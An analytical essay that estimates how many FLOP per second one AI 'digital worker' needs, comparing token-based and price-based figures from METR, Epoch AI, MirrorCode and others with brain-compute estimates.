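The figure of two FLOP per parameter leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with all the text before it. For each earlier token, attention in a standard design takes about four FLOP times the number of layers times the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers and lists of 10,000 numbers, that is 4 million FLOP per earlier token. After 25,000 tokens of text, attention would add 10^11 FLOP to each new token, as much as Mistral Large 4 needs for its parameters. After a million tokens, the longest input Mistral's model accepts, it would add 4 × 10^12, and 10^15 FLOP/s would produce only about 240 tokens per second. Many newer designs need less computation because some of their layers compare each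 new token only with recent text.

Long inputs also slow a model down because the chip has to fetch stored information about the earlier text for every token the model writes. Epoch AI therefore modelled the time to read an input separately from the time to write the output when it estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce. In the formula for N, this slowdown lowers the utilisation but doesn't change the divisor.

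### Matching the speed of human words

The simplest token-based divisor assumes that one worker equals a model producing words as fast as a person does. In 2023, Davidson estimated that GPT-4 needed 10^12 FLOP per token, and he counted 10 tokens per second as one worker:

10^12 FLOP per token × 10 tokens per second = 10^13 FLOP/s

This is a hundredth of the usual brain figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. He calculated that, at that rate, the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it.

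OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred it from an estimate that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, and a common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. If N is the number of parameters:

6 × N × 20N = 3 × 10^25, so N = 5 × 10^11

*Counting AGIs* later used a figure of 1.76 trillion parameters, with perhaps a tenth of them active. That gives 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token and lowers Davidson's divisor to 3.5 × 10^12.

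Davidson meant 10 tokens per second to be an overestimate of how much a person writes, says and thinks. *Counting AGIs* also lists 5.28 tokens per second for reading and 1.16 for typing. An AI worker running on Mistral Large 4 at the typing rate would need 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so one H100 at its peak could run 16,000 such workers.

These divisors are probably too low, because they are based on the assumption that a model's token does as much work as a person's. Epoch AI took token counts from tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and these counts suggest that a model needs more tokens than a person for the same work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which is 28 to 280 tokens for each second of human work, or 3 to 33 times the speed of human thought. Using Epoch AI's guess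 of 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, the divisor is between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and METR approaches and estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. That is 70 times its brain-based count of 100,000, not about 500 times, as its article says. The eight-hour working day accounts for a factor of three, and most of the rest comes from using a lower figure for compute per worker. If 7 million workers shared the 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI thought OpenAI's inference chips could do each day, each would use about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s during an eight-hour shift, a twentieth of the brain figure.

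The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that a digital employee writes 57.6 million tokens in a month of 160 working hours. That is 100 tokens per second, which requires about 10^13 FLOP/s for a model like Mistral Large 4. The post concludes that the world could support only 6.8 million such workers in early 2026, about as many as Epoch AI had estimated for OpenAI alone.

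### Agents and repeated reading

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Most of the tokens it processes are input, because at each step the software sends the model the whole history of the job so far. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model receives 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. The total is:

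1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

Only 100,000 of these tokens are new. A provider can avoid most of the repeated work by caching, or keeping the results of earlier reading in memory. Mistral charges $0.70 for a million new input tokens and $0.07 for a million cached ones, which suggests how much caching saves.

Repeated reading makes a large difference to the divisor from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR gave to both agents and human experts in 2024. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, quotes METR's finding that an agent used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an average 8-hour run. If the model had 10^11 active parameters, each token took 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so if the model recomputed every input token:

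29,500,000 × 2 × 10^11 / 28,800 ≈ 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s

If only the output counts:

499,000 × 2 × 10^11 / 28,800 ≈ 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

With good caching, the figure lies between these two, because the model still has to process new text once. If a tenth of the input was new, the figure would be about 2.4 × 10^13. METR noted that its runs could have cost much less with proper caching, so the computation they used may have been nearer the high figure.

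Both results can serve as the divisor only if an agent achieves as much in eight hours as an expert does. If the agent achieved half as much, the divisor would double. If it never reached the expert's result however long it ran, these figures would be the compute needed to run an agent but not to replace the expert.

### Half an H100 per expert

Milkweed estimated that half an hour on an H100 could replace an hour of expert work, on tasks that models can already do. That is equivalent to half an H100 per worker, which has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. But at the 5% to 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes, half an H100 does only 5 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s.

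Milkweed based its estimate on prices. It calculated that $80 of tokens replaced 13 hours of human labour, or about $6 per hour, and that this was half the cost of renting an H100 for an hour from Amazon, which implies a rental price of about $12. According to Epoch AI, one-year rentals of H100s cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. At $2 an hour, the same $6 would rent three H100s, and the divisor would rise sixfold to 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s at peak. A divisor calculated this way can therefore change with rental prices even when the model, the task and the arithmetic it needs stay the same.

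Milkweed's figure of 13 hours is also doubtful, because METR's RE-Bench experts worked for eight. METR paid them $1,855 on average, and elsewhere valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, the pay of a Google engineer. Milkweed's figure probably comes from dividing $1,855 by $143.61, which gives 12.9 hours. Using eight hours instead would raise the cost to $10 for each hour of human work and the divisor by about 60%.

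The price of a token also has to cover more than the chips, including staff and profit, so a dollar spent on tokens buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent renting chips. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, one dollar buys 100,000 tokens, which take 10^16 to 6 × 10^16 FLOP. The same dollar would rent an H100 for half an hour at $2 an hour, enough for 1.8 × 10^17 to 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP at 5% to 30% utilisation. The rented chip could therefore do between 3 and 110 times as much arithmetic as the tokens need. For Mistral Large 4, whose output costs $2.10 per million tokens, the ratio is about 4 to 20.

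Converting prices into chips therefore probably overstates the compute per worker, unless the developer sells its tokens at a loss. The conversion is still useful when nobody has published the number of tokens. At $2 per H100-hour, each dollar spent per hour of human work corresponds to at most half an H100. Half an H100 provides 10^15 FLOP/s at peak, or 5 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s after accounting for utilisation.

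### A large software project

The longest task with a published cost comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test in which a model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of human work. The model cost $0.37 to $3.14 per hour of that work, which gives a divisor of 2 × 10^13 to 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. During the run, the model did the work of 6 to 49 engineers.

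The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so the work was nearly complete. But gotree's code is public, and the model may have seen it in training. If the model remembered the code, the task would take less compute than equally difficult work on something new. Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to remember.

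### Costs near the limit of a model's ability

The divisor rises steeply as tasks approach the hardest a model can do. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a 2025 METR chart to calculate what several models cost per hour of human work they replaced. At the task length where each model was cheapest, the cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

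GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. Grok 4's cost rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour as tasks approached the longest it could manage. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could manage, which is almost three times as much as the engineer. At $2 per H100-hour and 5% to 30% utilisation, $350 an hour buys between 2 × 10^16 and 1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is at the top of the range of estimates for the brain.

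Ord warns against relying too much on the figures for OpenAI's models. METR seems to have estimated their prices from an older model's prices, and the true costs may be several times lower. But overestimating the price by a constant factor would not explain why GPT-5's hourly cost rose ninefold between 45-minute and two-hour tasks.

### The implied divisors

The table gives useful FLOP/s per worker, for comparison with the range of 10^13 to 10^17 for the brain. The rows based on prices, except for Milkweed's own estimate, assume $2 per H100-hour and 5% to 30% utilisation.

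| Evidence | Basis | Divisor, FLOP/s | Compared with the brain range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing speed, Mistral Large 4 | Tokens | 10^11 | Below |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | Tokens | 10^13 | Bottom |
| Digital employee, 100 tokens per second | Tokens | 10^13 | Bottom |
| GPT-5 on one-hour METR tasks | Tokens | 3 × 10^12–1.7 × 10^14 | Below and lower half |
| RE-Bench, 8-hour runs | Tokens | 3.5 × 10^12–2 × 10^14 | Below and lower half |
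| Milkweed, H100 at $12 an hour | Price | 5 × 10^13–3 × 10^14 | Lower half |
| Milkweed, H100 at $2 an hour | Price | 3 × 10^14–2 × 10^15 | Middle |
| MirrorCode, gotree | Price | 2 × 10^13–9 × 10^14 | Lower half |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks (Ord) | Price | 7 × 10^14–4 × 10^15 | Middle |
| GPT-5 on two-hour tasks (Ord) | Price | 6 × 10^15–4 × 10^16 | Upper half |
| o3 on 90-minute tasks (Ord) | Price | 2 × 10^16–10^17 | Top |

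For tasks well within a model's ability, most of the evidence suggests that the compute per worker is less than 10^15 FLOP/s. All the token-based figures are below that, and so is the price-based figure for gotree, even though prices tend to overstate compute. Dividing by 10^15 would therefore undercount the workers for such tasks, in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more. The figures above 10^15 come from prices, and the highest are for tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

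The rows are not independent, because most rely on METR's tasks. Nearly all the tasks are in software, where a program can check the result and models have been trained heavily. The table has no measurements for managers, lawyers or teachers. The post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* calls the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work a poorly measured variable, and it is especially poorly measured outside programming.

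### Why the tasks do not agree on one number

Dividing global compute by a single number would work only if a model's computation rose in proportion to the time a person needs for the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running each of eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. Experts had estimated how long a professional developer would need for each problem.

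The rank correlation between human time and tokens was weak, at 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both put the problems in the same order. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and 11% of those rated at over an hour took fewer than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

The problem that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. For a model with 10^11 active parameters that recomputed all its input, the divisor for the first problem would be at least 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s if a person would have taken an hour to solve it, and at least 10^14 FLOP/s if a person would have taken four hours.

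Token use also depends on the model. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. One reason is that the models that used more tokens often returned to files they had already opened. For several of them, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file. Token use also varied when the same model ran four times on the same problem. The highest count was typically twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest.

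A job contains many tasks, so its divisor is an average of theirs, weighted by the share of a person's hours that each one takes. This gives expensive tasks a large influence. Suppose that a model can do 90% of a job at 10^13 FLOP/s and the other 10% at 10^15:

0.9 × 10^13 + 0.1 × 10^15 ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s

The hard 10% of the job uses more than 90% of the computation, so estimating compute per worker from the easy part alone would overstate the number of workers by a factor of 11.

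### Failed attempts and unsolved tasks

Failed attempts also use computation. If an agent succeeds with probability p, and a failure uses as much computation as a success, the average computation per finished task is the computation for one attempt divided by p. The best model on MirrorCode solved 56% of the tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That success rate would raise the divisor by a factor of 1.8. The factor is two for Ord's figures at a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

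This correction is too small if failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones, as Bai and colleagues found. The models they tested generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. The researchers suggest that models keep searching and rereading because they cannot reliably detect which problems they are unable to solve. The correction also assumes that somebody notices the failure. A test can detect failures in software, but in other work a person may have to check every result.

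People also do some of the work in runs that succeed. The investor Tunguz notes that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents did in a recent six-month period needed human intervention. If an agent needs an engineer's help for one hour of an eight-hour task, it has replaced at most seven hours of human work, so the compute per worker is at least 14% higher than an estimate based on tokens alone.

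The 100 problems that no model solved have no finite divisor for those models, and more computation might not have helped. When Bai and colleagues compared each model's four runs on the same problem, success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. MirrorCode's current leaderboard allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. With a model like Mistral Large 4, a failed attempt of that size could use 10^21 FLOP if the model recomputed all its input. For a program that would take an engineer three months, that is about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s over the engineer's working hours, without a finished program.

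A count that includes only solved tasks therefore covers a changing set of jobs. As models improve, tasks that had no finite divisor get one, which is often high at first, but the cost of a fixed level of ability then falls quickly. Milkweed reports that the price of a million tokens of GPT-4 quality fell from about $40 to $0.10 in less than two years. It calculates that if costs keep falling at least tenfold a year, the world's chips could go from matching 1% of knowledge workers in 2025 to matching all of them in 2027.

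At the frontier, however, the compute needed to do an hour of human work may be rising. Ord estimates that over seven years the parameter counts of leading models grew 4,000-fold and the tokens they used per task grew 100,000-fold. Multiplying these gives 4 × 10^8 times as much arithmetic per task. The tasks also grew several thousand-fold, from a few seconds of human work to a few hours, so by this estimate the arithmetic per human hour rose roughly 100,000-fold. The true rise is smaller, because newer models use only some of their parameters for each token and caching avoids much of the repeated processing of the same text.

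Tunguz finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's figures for its own staff. He calculates that a 40-fold increase in spending on compute bought three times as many hours of work, so each hour cost about 13 times as much as before. Some of that money may have gone to harder tasks that the company had started giving its agents, in which case the higher cost per hour would reflect those tasks more than waste.
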